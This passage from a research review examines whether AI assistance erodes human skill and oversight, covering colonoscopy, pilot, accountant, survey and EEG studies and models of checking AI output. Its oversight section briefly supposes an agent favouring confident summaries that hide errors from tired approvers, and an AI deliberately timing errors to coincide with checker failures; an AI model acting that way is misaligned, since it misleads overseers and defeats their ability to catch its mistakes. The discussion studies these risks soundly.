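The AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they seem to have kept little of the gain afterwards. Their average rate in the last phase was still above their starting average by about half of the gain, mostly because the three with the lowest starting rates did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase and so had little influence on its average. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination, the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared.

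The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of two or three. A study would need about 3,400 examinations in each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall from 28%, and the experienced doctors did a little over 1,000. Three of the doctors found polyps more often after the AI than before it, and three found them less often.

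The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right, since a true loss of about four points would fit well within both confidence intervals. The Polish study counted adenomas, which a laboratory has to confirm. The Norwegian measure relies on doctors to estimate each polyp's size during the examination and leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were missing mainly small adenomas, the Norwegian measure would detect little of that loss.

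The experienced Norwegian doctors may have kept their skills because they had never relied on the AI. It didn't raise their detection rate even while it was on. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using such a system, largely because its false alarms distracted them. A doctor who ignores the AI gets as much practice as before. But this can't fully explain the difference between the countries, because the Polish doctors were highly experienced too.

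A Japanese study of about the same size also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its colonoscopy units. They analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. In examinations without AI, doctors whose detection rate started at 25% or higher improved over time, and the others stayed about the same.

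Pedersen and colleagues point out that the result is hard to interpret because three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. That improvement could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise favourable editorial, notes that the study team included developers of the AI system.

In the Japanese data, oddly, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter to *Endoscopy* suggests that the AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. But UCSF CODEX notes that cancers are usually much easier to see than small polyps, so a difference between the patients seems more likely. If the patients examined without AI had more to find, that may partly explain why the doctors' unassisted rates held up.

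Even if doctors do lose skill, patients wouldn't necessarily be worse off overall. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of 4.9 points. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 4.9 points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers it by 6 points when it is off. A hospital would then find adenomas in fewer patients overall only if it did more than about 45% of its examinations without AI. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the 4.9-point and 6-point figures come from very different hospitals.

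### Lost skill or lower effort?

A lower detection rate could mean that doctors have lost skill and fail to recognize a flat, pale polyp when they look at it, or that they are making less effort and move the camera past it too quickly. The Polish study measured little else that could distinguish between these explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues explain their result mostly by reduced effort, suggesting that doctors used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The study had no records of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped. If they had spent nine minutes before the AI was introduced and seven on later days without it, for example, lower effort would be the obvious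 explanation.

An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues suggests one way doctors could lose skills. People's eyes travelled less across colonoscopy images when AI was marking polyps. If doctors get used to waiting for the marker, they may keep searching less widely when they work without AI. But as Zhou notes, the experiment didn't test whether using AI changes how doctors perform later.

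Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose that doctors are redirecting their attention. For example, a doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel. If so, some other part of the examination should have improved. The few other results that Budzyń and colleagues reported show no clear improvement, but the researchers didn't measure how well the doctors exposed the lining.

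The timing of the tests may also matter. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Effort should recover quickly once people know the AI isn't coming back, while a lost skill should take practice to rebuild. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the Polish effect may be temporary, which would fit a drop in effort. The Norwegian result would look the same if the AI had never had any effect. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses.

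Lower effort is a less convincing explanation for the pilots and accountants. The pilots knew that researchers were watching them, and the accountants had to get the figures right to do their jobs. Both groups had also gone years without practising the tasks they found hard. Their cases are better evidence of lost skill than the colonoscopy studies, even though those studies have far more data.

### Does this apply to writing, analysis and legal work?

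A doctor who uses AI to spot polyps during a colonoscopy still carries out the whole examination. A chatbot can write the entire first draft of a report or legal brief, which takes away much more of the practice, so the loss of skill could be larger in writing than in colonoscopy. But a momentary lapse matters less in writing, because a lawyer can reread a paragraph, whereas a polyp may be in view for only a few seconds.

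In the studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviewed, AI improved doctors' performance at detecting things in images but not at open-ended diagnosis, for which the review found only one randomized trial. Since AI's benefits in visual tasks don't reliably carry over to other tasks, its effects on skill probably don't carry over any more reliably.

The pilots' thinking tasks are more like analysis. Tracking an aircraft's position and noticing that an instrument must be wrong are somewhat like following a company's debt through its accounts and noticing that a figure can't be right. But the pilots had stopped navigating by radio beacon altogether, whereas a lawyer who uses a chatbot for first drafts may still read cases, question witnesses and argue in court, which all exercise some of the same reasoning as drafting.

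The accountants are the closest match, since their office work followed rules and required judgement. But their software had done nearly the whole task for more than a decade. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, so people who use it for some of their work have had much less time to forget their skills.

Direct evidence on experienced knowledge workers is thin. In their July 2026 review, Margondai and colleagues could cite only industry data and self-reports for deskilling in software engineering. Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested mostly junior engineers on an unfamiliar library, so it measured learning rather than the loss of existing skills. The customer support agents who worked during AI outages provide a closer test of unassisted performance, and they were faster than before they had the AI. But their speed is weak evidence of whether they could still solve a difficult problem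 alone, and many of them were new to the job.

Colonoscopy is also unusually easy to study. Clinics record what each doctor finds, so researchers could compare the months before and after the clinics introduced AI. Law firms don't usually record how often a partner spots a weak argument without help. If that ability declined by a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, the firm would probably have no figures showing it.

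## Do surveys and brain recordings show people thinking less?

Few employers test what their staff can do without AI. Researchers have often asked people how much they think when they use it, or recorded their brain activity as they work. Some results made alarming headlines. But none of the main studies measured how well the same people worked without AI before and after they started using it, so none can show that anyone lost a skill.

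### What office workers reported

Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*). They asked participants for real examples of tasks and whether they had thought critically about each one. Participants said they had for 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

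People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with half the odds of reporting it. Someone with a 60% chance of reporting it at one level of confidence would have about a 43% chance one point higher. People who were confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's answer, reported critical thinking more often.

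Most participants also said that thinking took less effort with AI. For understanding and organizing ideas, 79% of their ratings were "less" or "much less" effort. For evaluating and checking quality, 55% of ratings were for less effort and 16% were for more. Their comments suggest that effort moved from finding information and drafting text to checking facts and adapting the output. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws complained that it made things up to agree with him, so he had to spend valuable time verifying its answers.

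Thinking less about some tasks is reasonable. Fifty-five participants mentioned work they considered trivial, such as social media posts. A sales representative gave a more worrying reason. Missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, which left little time to ponder the results.

These answers show what people noticed about their own thinking, which may differ from how well they thought. Lee and colleagues found that some participants confused easier work with less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. A programmer who lets an AI write the routine code and spends the morning on the design might report less effort despite thinking just as hard. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), a study of students, also relied entirely on self-reports and acknowledges that people may misjudge their own thinking. The Turkish students who practised with an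 ordinary chatbot did misjudge their learning.

Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation, but Berger (2025), in *AI might already be warping our brains*, covered the survey under a headline about judgement left "atrophied and unprepared". The phrase comes from the introduction to Lee and colleagues' paper, which summarizes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when machines do the routine work, people get too little practice to handle the exceptions. The survey didn't test this argument, though it may well be right.

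### Essay writers in EEG caps

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, randomly assigned 54 people, mostly Boston-area university students, to write essays with ChatGPT, with Google or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. They wore caps with 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate "connectivity", or how strongly the signal at one electrode predicted the signal at another.

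Overall, connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. The researchers use the term "cognitive debt" for the idea that saving effort now weakens people's thinking later. They conclude that their results point to "a likely decrease in learning skills".

The detailed results are less uniform. In the alpha band, a frequency range of brain waves, 79 connections were significantly stronger in the group without tools and 42 in the ChatGPT group. In the faster beta band, 49 were stronger without tools and 58 with ChatGPT. Thirty-two electrodes give about 1,000 possible connections, so even if the groups didn't differ, about 50 connections in each band would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, unless the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

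Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, object that the paper doesn't make clear how far it applied such a correction. They also calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is stricter than the more usual 80% chance, which by the same method would take about 100 people, still nearly twice as many as took part.

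Even if the difference in connectivity is real, it isn't a sign of damage. Getting an essay from ChatGPT is easier than writing one, and by the third session the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting. A person's heart also beats more slowly in a lift than on the stairs, but that doesn't show that taking the lift has weakened it. Kosmyna told Nature that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, according to *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Scientific American's reprint of the Nature article. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

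After each session, the researchers asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. The first session produced the study's most striking result, but the gap was much smaller in the next two:

| Group | Correct quotes, session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Google | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| No tools | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

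By the second session, participants knew the question was coming. Most ChatGPT users could then answer it, and the remaining differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. Some participants may have memorized a sentence, and Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one shows much about learning. The interviewers also asked people to summarize their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report the results. The Google group quoted about as well as the group without tools, which fits poorly with the theory that people build up more cognitive debt the more they delegate.

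### What happened when the groups switched

Only the fourth session could have shown an effect that outlasted the use of ChatGPT, and 18 people came back for it. Nine of them had used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions and now wrote without tools, while the other nine did the reverse. All of them chose a topic they had already written about.

The former ChatGPT users' brain connectivity was lower than the level the group without tools had reached by its third session. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that earlier ChatGPT use had a lingering effect. But the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had already done so twice. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity was higher than the comparison group's had been in its first session. The researchers hadn't recorded the ChatGPT users writing unaided before they began using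 ChatGPT in the study, so the study can't show whether their connectivity had declined.

Returning to an old topic also complicates the comparison. In the Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, suggests that rewriting an essay may draw on different mental resources from writing about something new. Stanković and colleagues propose adding groups that return to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, which would help separate the effect of switching tools from that of repeating a topic.

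The former ChatGPT users had no obvious trouble remembering what they wrote unaided. Seven of the nine quoted their new essay correctly, compared with one of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT. These figures come from the paper's account of the interviews. Stanković and colleagues point out that the paper's discussion section reports the opposite.

One result suggests that the ChatGPT users had retained less from the earlier sessions. Only three of the nine recognized all three topics they had written about, while all nine people from the group without tools did. This fits the randomized experiments in which people who took answers from an AI learned less. But it suggests weaker memory for particular essays, not a weaker ability to write them.

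People who switched to ChatGPT after writing three essays unaided showed higher brain connectivity than the original ChatGPT group had. Kosmyna thinks the timing of AI use may matter, and that students might stay more engaged if they write something themselves first. The idea is sensible to test, but a comparison based on nine people rewriting old essays is too limited to establish it.

In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" and "damage" about the study. Axios reported this request in an article called *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025). Journalists share the blame for the alarm with the paper itself, whose abstract says that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months.

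### Do heavy users think less critically?

In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often tended to score lower on critical thinking. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, the link was strongest among younger people and was mediated by cognitive offloading, with frequent users offloading more and people who offloaded more scoring lower. PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) reports that the measures combined self-ratings with performance tests. This makes the survey somewhat more informative about skill than self-ratings alone, but Gerlich measured everyone only once.

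Education could explain some of the correlation. In September 2025 Gerlich published a *Correction* (2025) because one table had appeared twice in place of another. In the corrected table, education level accounts for more than 80% of the variation in "deep thinking activities". Background characteristics rarely explain that much in a survey, so either this measure is nearly a proxy for education or something about the data needs explaining. Gerlich states that the correction doesn't affect the study's conclusions.

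Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and maths students at five North American universities. In a single questionnaire that took 7 to 10 minutes, students rated their trust in generative AI, how routinely they used it and how they approached their coursework. In the researchers' statistical model, a student whose use was one standard deviation higher reported:

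- 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, meaning that they monitored their own understanding less;
- 0.41 less critical thinking;
- 0.21 less need to understand why things work.

Students who enjoyed technology, felt confident with it and were comfortable taking risks used AI more and reported less of all three. Neither seniority nor experience with AI detectably changed these relationships. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who delegate their thinking get worse at it and so delegate more. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because the paper contains errors. For example, it gives the indirect effect of trust on reflection as −0.39, which is outside its reported 95% confidence interval of −0.54 to −0.45.

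A bigger problem is that people who think less may choose to use AI more. Suppose 50 students like to work things out and 50 just want to finish. Ten of the first group and 40 of the second use a chatbot every day. In a survey, 80% of daily users would be students who just want to finish, compared with 20% of everyone else, even if the chatbot had changed nobody. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. They assume in their model that AI use affects thinking habits, and a survey taken at one time can't test that.

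People's existing habits seem to matter. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who generally reflected more on their work were also more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI. Existing habits and AI use could both play a part, since a student who dislikes effort might use a chatbot more and then get even less practice.

### What professionals fear

Programmers have also begun to use "cognitive debt" to mean the feeling that they no longer understand their own software. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviews what software practitioners wrote about this between early 2025 and September 2026. It collects descriptions of the problem's signs, causes and effects, and of what people do about it.

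The review included only sources that discussed cognitive debt and offered reflections, evidence or examples. A programmer who had used AI for a year and noticed no loss of understanding would have had little reason to write one. The review can therefore help identify what worries programmers and what researchers should measure, but it can't show how many programmers have the problem.

Surveys that ask nurses, doctors or executives whether AI will weaken skills have a similar limitation. They measure concern, which may come from experience, from watching colleagues or from reading headlines about brain rot. A lack of concern wouldn't be reassuring either, since some of the Finnish accountants found out what they had forgotten only after their company removed the software.

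### What would a convincing long-term study need?

A convincing study would test how well people work without AI before they start using it, then randomly give some of them access and retest everyone over several years. The tests should include finding errors in AI output as well as doing the work from scratch. The results should also matter to the people taking the tests, or a lower score might only mean that heavy users had stopped trying. Repeating the tests after a few weeks of practice without AI would help show whether any loss was easy to reverse.

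The study would need about 400 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small but could matter across a profession. If a third dropped out, it would have to start with about 1,200 people in total. Stanković and colleagues also recommend letting people use AI more naturally and giving them enough time for the task, because some of the essay writers said they hadn't had enough.

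Keeping the comparison group away from AI would probably be the hardest part. An employer can withhold its own AI system, but staff can still use chatbots on their phones. It could instead introduce AI to its teams in random order and record how much each person uses it, though the comparison would end once every team had access.

The analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform comes closest in length, at ten years, and *PAUSE* describes the harm to students' later performance on supervised questions as "durable". But it lacks the most important part of the design, because the researchers couldn't identify which students used AI. Kosmyna and Hauptmann announced in their FAQ that their next study would be about "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and let an AI write it. They had already collected the data by then, only about two and a half years after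 ChatGPT came out, so that study is unlikely to show how programmers' skills change over many years.

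## Does weaker skill lead to worse checking?

If people who lose skill also become worse at catching an AI's errors, the two harms of overreliance make each other worse. The analyst hands more of her work to the chatbot, so she practises less and her skill weakens. She then misses more of the chatbot's errors, so she stays confident in it and hands over still more.

Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of every 100 summaries wrong. In her first year the analyst catches 8 of the 10, so the chatbot seems to be wrong 8% of the time. Two years later its error rate is the same, but she catches only 3, so it seems to be wrong 3% of the time. She would conclude that the chatbot had improved and could reasonably decide to check less.

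The evidence for each step varies a great deal:

| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation reduces practice | True almost by definition for the delegated task | People may practise the same skill in other work |
| Less practice weakens skill | Randomized trials lasting 10 to 15 minutes, and studies of pilots and endoscopists | Randomized trials lasting months or years |
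| Weaker skill lets more errors through | Less experienced radiologists accepted more wrong suggestions | Tests of the same people before and after they lose skill |
| Unnoticed errors keep confidence high | People relied less on a faulty AI once they learned the right answers | Evidence from ordinary work |

The trials by Liu and colleagues in the second row measured how well people solved problems, not how well they checked an AI's answers. There is also some evidence that recent practice matters more than long experience. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

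The claim that weaker skill leads to missed errors has the least direct support. The experienced radiologists may have differed from the novices in many ways besides practice. The trial of engineers who learned a software library with AI came closer to a direct test. They did worst on questions about finding errors, but the trial covered a single short task. Gan and Gan conclude that no study has isolated the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors unaided.

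### The ironies of automation

The classic argument for this chain concerns industrial plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to operators, who then have to watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over usually requires more skill than normal because the situation is unusual, but the operators no longer do the routine work that kept them in practice. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked.

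Watching the system isn't easy either. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people do, Bainbridge argued, the operator has been given "an impossible task", because they have no good basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject.

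Some of Bainbridge's argument applies less to chatbots. A plant operator may have seconds to react, while a lawyer can spend an afternoon looking up the cases in a brief. But a wrong summary doesn't set off an alarm, as a failing plant often does. Bainbridge drew on studies of operators and did not test the whole argument. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

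### Six months of heavier AI use

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a campus of Germany's Deggendorf Institute of Technology three times in about six months to look for changes. The surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, participants rated their own ability to check answers and attempted the same four maths problems, with ChatGPT if they wanted it. The easiest problem was to find 20% of 150, and the hardest was to maximize a profit under several constraints.

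| Measure | First survey | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI daily | 52% | 64% | 96% |
| Said they could check answers to difficult problems | 86% | 91% | 68% |
| Said they could check answers to complex problems | 65% | 73% | 59% |
| Answers correct, all four problems | 75% | 76% | 72% |
| Answers correct, hardest problem | 50% | 47% | 48% |

As AI use rose, the number of people confident in checking difficult problems fell from about 18 of 21 in the first survey to about 15 of 22 in the third. That fits the idea that relying on AI weakens skill and so leads to worse checking, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People also joined and left between surveys, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. Even a real fall in confidence could be a good sign, if people had learned how hard AI answers are to check. Meanwhile, the share who said they could prove that their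 own answer to the hardest problem was correct rose from 67% to 80%.

In the study's third survey, 94% of those who answered believed their solution to the hardest problem was right, but only 48% of the submitted solutions were. (A summary table in the paper gives 13% correct, which conflicts with the paper's count of 11 correct answers out of 23.) The 94% fits 15 people out of 16, so several participants seem to have skipped the question about belief. At least 4 of those 15 must have been wrong. That is some evidence of overconfidence, but there was already plenty in the first survey, where 93% believed their answer to a probability problem was right and 65% of the answers were.

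Nobody in the study by Hümmer and colleagues had to find an error in an AI's answer. They acknowledge this and suggest that future studies give people deliberately faulty solutions. The study also had no comparison group without AI, and accuracy hardly changed, so it doesn't show that anyone's skill or checking got worse.

### A mathematical model of decline

With so little long-term data, researchers have also tried to work out where such feedback could lead. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, describe human ability with two variables on an IQ-style scale. *X* is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and *Y* is crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. Without AI, they change over time as follows:

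d*X*/d*t* = 8.37 − 0.244*X* + 0.125*Y*

d*Y*/d*t* = 2.13 − 0.155*Y* + 0.161*X*

The negative terms reduce each ability in proportion to its level. The last term in each equation represents how reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and how knowledge helps them reason. The abilities settle at *X* = 87.7 and *Y* = 104.5, roughly the levels the researchers assume for a 60-year-old.

A third variable, *Z*, is the AI's capability. It changes each coefficient *b* on *X* and *Y* to *b* + *ωH*, where *ω* is the largest change AI can cause and *H* = *R*⁴/(*R*⁴ + 1). *R* is *Z* divided by a combined measure of human ability, so *H* rises from 0 towards 1 as AI improves. At the researchers' reference point, *R* is 0.54 and *H* is 0.08, so AI has about 8% of its maximum effect. *Z* quickly approaches a ceiling of *K*₀ + 0.22*X* + 0.31*Y*, where *K*₀ is the part that doesn't depend on human ability.

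Whether people gain or lose depends on the balance between two effects. Let *n* be how much AI strengthens the downward pull on reasoning, and *p* how much it strengthens reasoning's contribution to knowledge, each as a proportion of the original coefficient when *H* is 1. If *p* is smaller than *n*, both abilities decline. If *p* is between *n* and 1.89*n*, knowledge rises but reasoning falls. Above 1.89*n*, both rise. With *n* = 0.5 and *K*₀ = 0, the abilities settle at these levels:

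| *p* | Reasoning (87.7 without AI) | Knowledge (104.5 without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.9 | 100.4 |
| 0.70 | 85.6 | 107.9 |
| 1.20 | 90.0 | 116.7 |

In these runs people reach a new stable level, but the model can also produce a collapse. In one case, AI instead weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge, with *ω* equal to −1.5 times the original coefficient. As AI improves and *K*₀ rises, both abilities settle at lower and lower levels until *K*₀ reaches 11.98. Beyond that point, no stable level has any positive amount of knowledge, so a small further improvement in AI makes the loss continue instead of leveling off.

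Jolakoski and colleagues chose the values of *ω* rather than estimating them from data, so the model shows only what could happen under certain assumptions. It has no variable for errors or checking. It is useful here mainly for showing that AI can harm one ability without causing overall decline, if AI also helps people learn enough.

### Can people check work they couldn't do?

Losing a skill doesn't make people worse at checking answers if the checking doesn't require that skill, and often it doesn't. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls this a bounded check, because it confirms an answer without redoing the work.

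Other checks require much of the skill needed to do the task. Suppose a chatbot predicts that 100 fish in a lake, doubling every year, will number 3,200 after five years, but the lake has food for only 1,000. A student can check the multiplication in seconds. To catch the error, she has to question the assumption that the population will keep doubling, which takes much of the understanding she would need to build the model herself.

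Osano argues that such checks take essentially the same competence as doing the work, and often more. That is probably too strong, since many people can follow a proof they could never have discovered. But people who can follow an argument may still miss a flaw in it. Osano cites research in which undergraduates were often poor at judging whether a supposed proof was valid and relied on features such as its format and symbols. In legal work, a database search can expose a fake case, but it takes a lawyer who knows the client to spot a needless concession.

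Some checks need no human skill. Proof assistants such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof, however little mathematics the user knows. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement captures what people wanted to prove. If a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer has to realize that the statement must also require the list to contain all the original items.

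Most professional work has no formal statement to check it against, and programmers often use tests that cover only some cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can review the first AI's outputs, but it helps least when both make the same mistakes. If the first AI is wrong 5% of the time and the second catches 90% of its errors, 0.5% of outputs still contain an error. That figure rises to 2.75% if half the errors come from a misconception that both share, and the second AI catches none of those but still catches 90% of the rest. A human reviewer may not help either if, as Gan and Gan warn, the person and the second AI rely on the same faulty reference material.

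A good AI checker also gives an organization less reason to keep its staff in practice. Gan and Gan simulated organizations that use an automated checker alongside human reviewers. The checker sometimes fails, and each organization chooses how much to spend on practice and training to keep the total cost of errors and upkeep as low as possible:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After ten periods without it |
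|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In Gan and Gan's model, the organization with the best checker stops routine practice entirely, so its staff catch few errors when the checker fails. They improve once they start training again. These results come from parameters that Gan and Gan chose, not from real workplaces.

Over a long period that includes failures, the organization misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the least informative checker, so it isn't being careless. Accepting the loss of human skill is reasonable if errors do about the same harm whenever they occur, but much harder to justify if an error during an outage could be catastrophic.

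### Can people become skilled at checking?

Someone who reviews AI output all day practices reviewing, so she might get better at finding errors even while she gets worse at producing the work. The customer support agents who judged an AI's suggestions seem to have learned from them, and the people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received feedback and payment.

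In both cases people could see how things turned out. Reviewers at work often can't, so more reviewing may make them faster and more confident but not more accurate. Margondai and colleagues also argue that the ability to evaluate output fades without practice.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in a long plan already under way. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt before agents change again. The comparison does seem weak, but people may still be able to learn to supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence against adaptation includes users' own reports and the brain recordings of essay writers, neither of which tested whether people got better at finding errors.

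### Who becomes the senior reviewer?

Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. Law firms and software companies may be in a similar position, because the people who review AI's work today learned their trade by doing the junior work that AI increasingly does.

Employers may also be hiring fewer juniors. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) describes a study of US payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. The occupations most exposed to AI have noticeably fewer young workers, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them rather than firing them. In the first version of the study, from August 2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. EconoTimes' *Companies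 Investing in AI Favor Experienced Workers as Newcomer Opportunities Narrow* reports that over the past year US employers advertised more jobs for experienced workers while opportunities for newcomers shrank.

AI is one possible cause. Many companies also hired heavily after the pandemic and may still be correcting for it, which would hurt newcomers most if companies stop recruiting before they start laying people off. Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that most firms will keep hiring for entry-level jobs. The number of these jobs could still fall, since a firm that cuts its intake from ten graduates to five is still hiring.

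Canadian HR Reporter's *How AI is closing the door on entry-level workers* (2026) quotes experts who warn of a "crisis" if the supply of future leaders fails. Any shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a firm hires ten graduates a year, and three of them become senior reviewers after ten years. If it halves its intake in 2026, it would still gain three senior reviewers a year until 2036, when the number would drop to one or two. Hiring more graduates then wouldn't help until 2046.

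Gan and Gan make a similar point about existing staff. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organization needs about 37% more skill than its minimum when an outage begins (1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37). Retraining people after something goes wrong doesn't protect the decisions they make before the training takes effect.

Even a firm that foresees a shortage of experts may train too few people, because it can hope to hire experts its competitors trained. But a shortage isn't inevitable, because firms may need fewer reviewers as AI improves, and juniors might learn faster with a good AI tutor than they did from routine work. Hiring figures aren't enough to tell whether a shortage is coming, because a firm could hire as many graduates as before and still produce few experts if those graduates spend their time approving drafts they don't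 understand.

### What this means for human oversight

Laws and company policies often rely on a person to catch an AI's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work. A reviewer could be well qualified when she starts and much less so three years later.

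Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As a general claim, this goes beyond the evidence. They rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill. Their argument about "approval fatigue" is stronger. In approval fatigue, an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Oversight can fail this way even if the user has lost no skill.

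Poor oversight could also affect how future AI systems behave, because developers often train models on human feedback. Suppose an agent can present a plan either with its doubts spelled out or as a short, confident summary. If tired users approve the summary more often, and developers treat approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries, which make errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but have not measured it. The risk is a good reason to doubt that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, since that training depends on the same human judgement.

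Averages can hide how weak oversight is at particular moments. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the best checker catches about 91% of errors over the long run, but only 21.5% when the checker fails after a long period of working well. Gan and Gan raise the possibility of AI errors timed to coincide with such failures. If an AI system did this deliberately, the 91% average would greatly overstate the protection from human reviewers.

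## What helps people check and keep their skills?

Software checks work just as well when the reviewer is tired or out of practice, and free ones exist for fake court citations. A person has to find most other errors, so researchers have tried redesigning chatbots to make people check more carefully. Other remedies aim to maintain people's skills, but few have been properly tested.

### Looking things up

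Anyone can paste a citation into CourtListener, Free Law Project's free case-law website, and see whether the case exists. According to Hicks, the page checks one citation at a time, so someone who pastes in a whole paragraph gets a result only for the first citation. Checking a full brief at once takes software that connects to the service, which few people representing themselves will have. People can also link CourtListener to several popular AI assistants, so that the assistant looks up real cases while it drafts.

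The argument for citation-lookup tools is that they cost little to use. If each lookup takes a minute, checking a brief with 30 citations takes half an hour, or $200 at a lawyer's rate of $400 an hour. But a lookup shows only that a case exists, and confirming this might make some lawyers less likely to read the case.

### Sources and explanations

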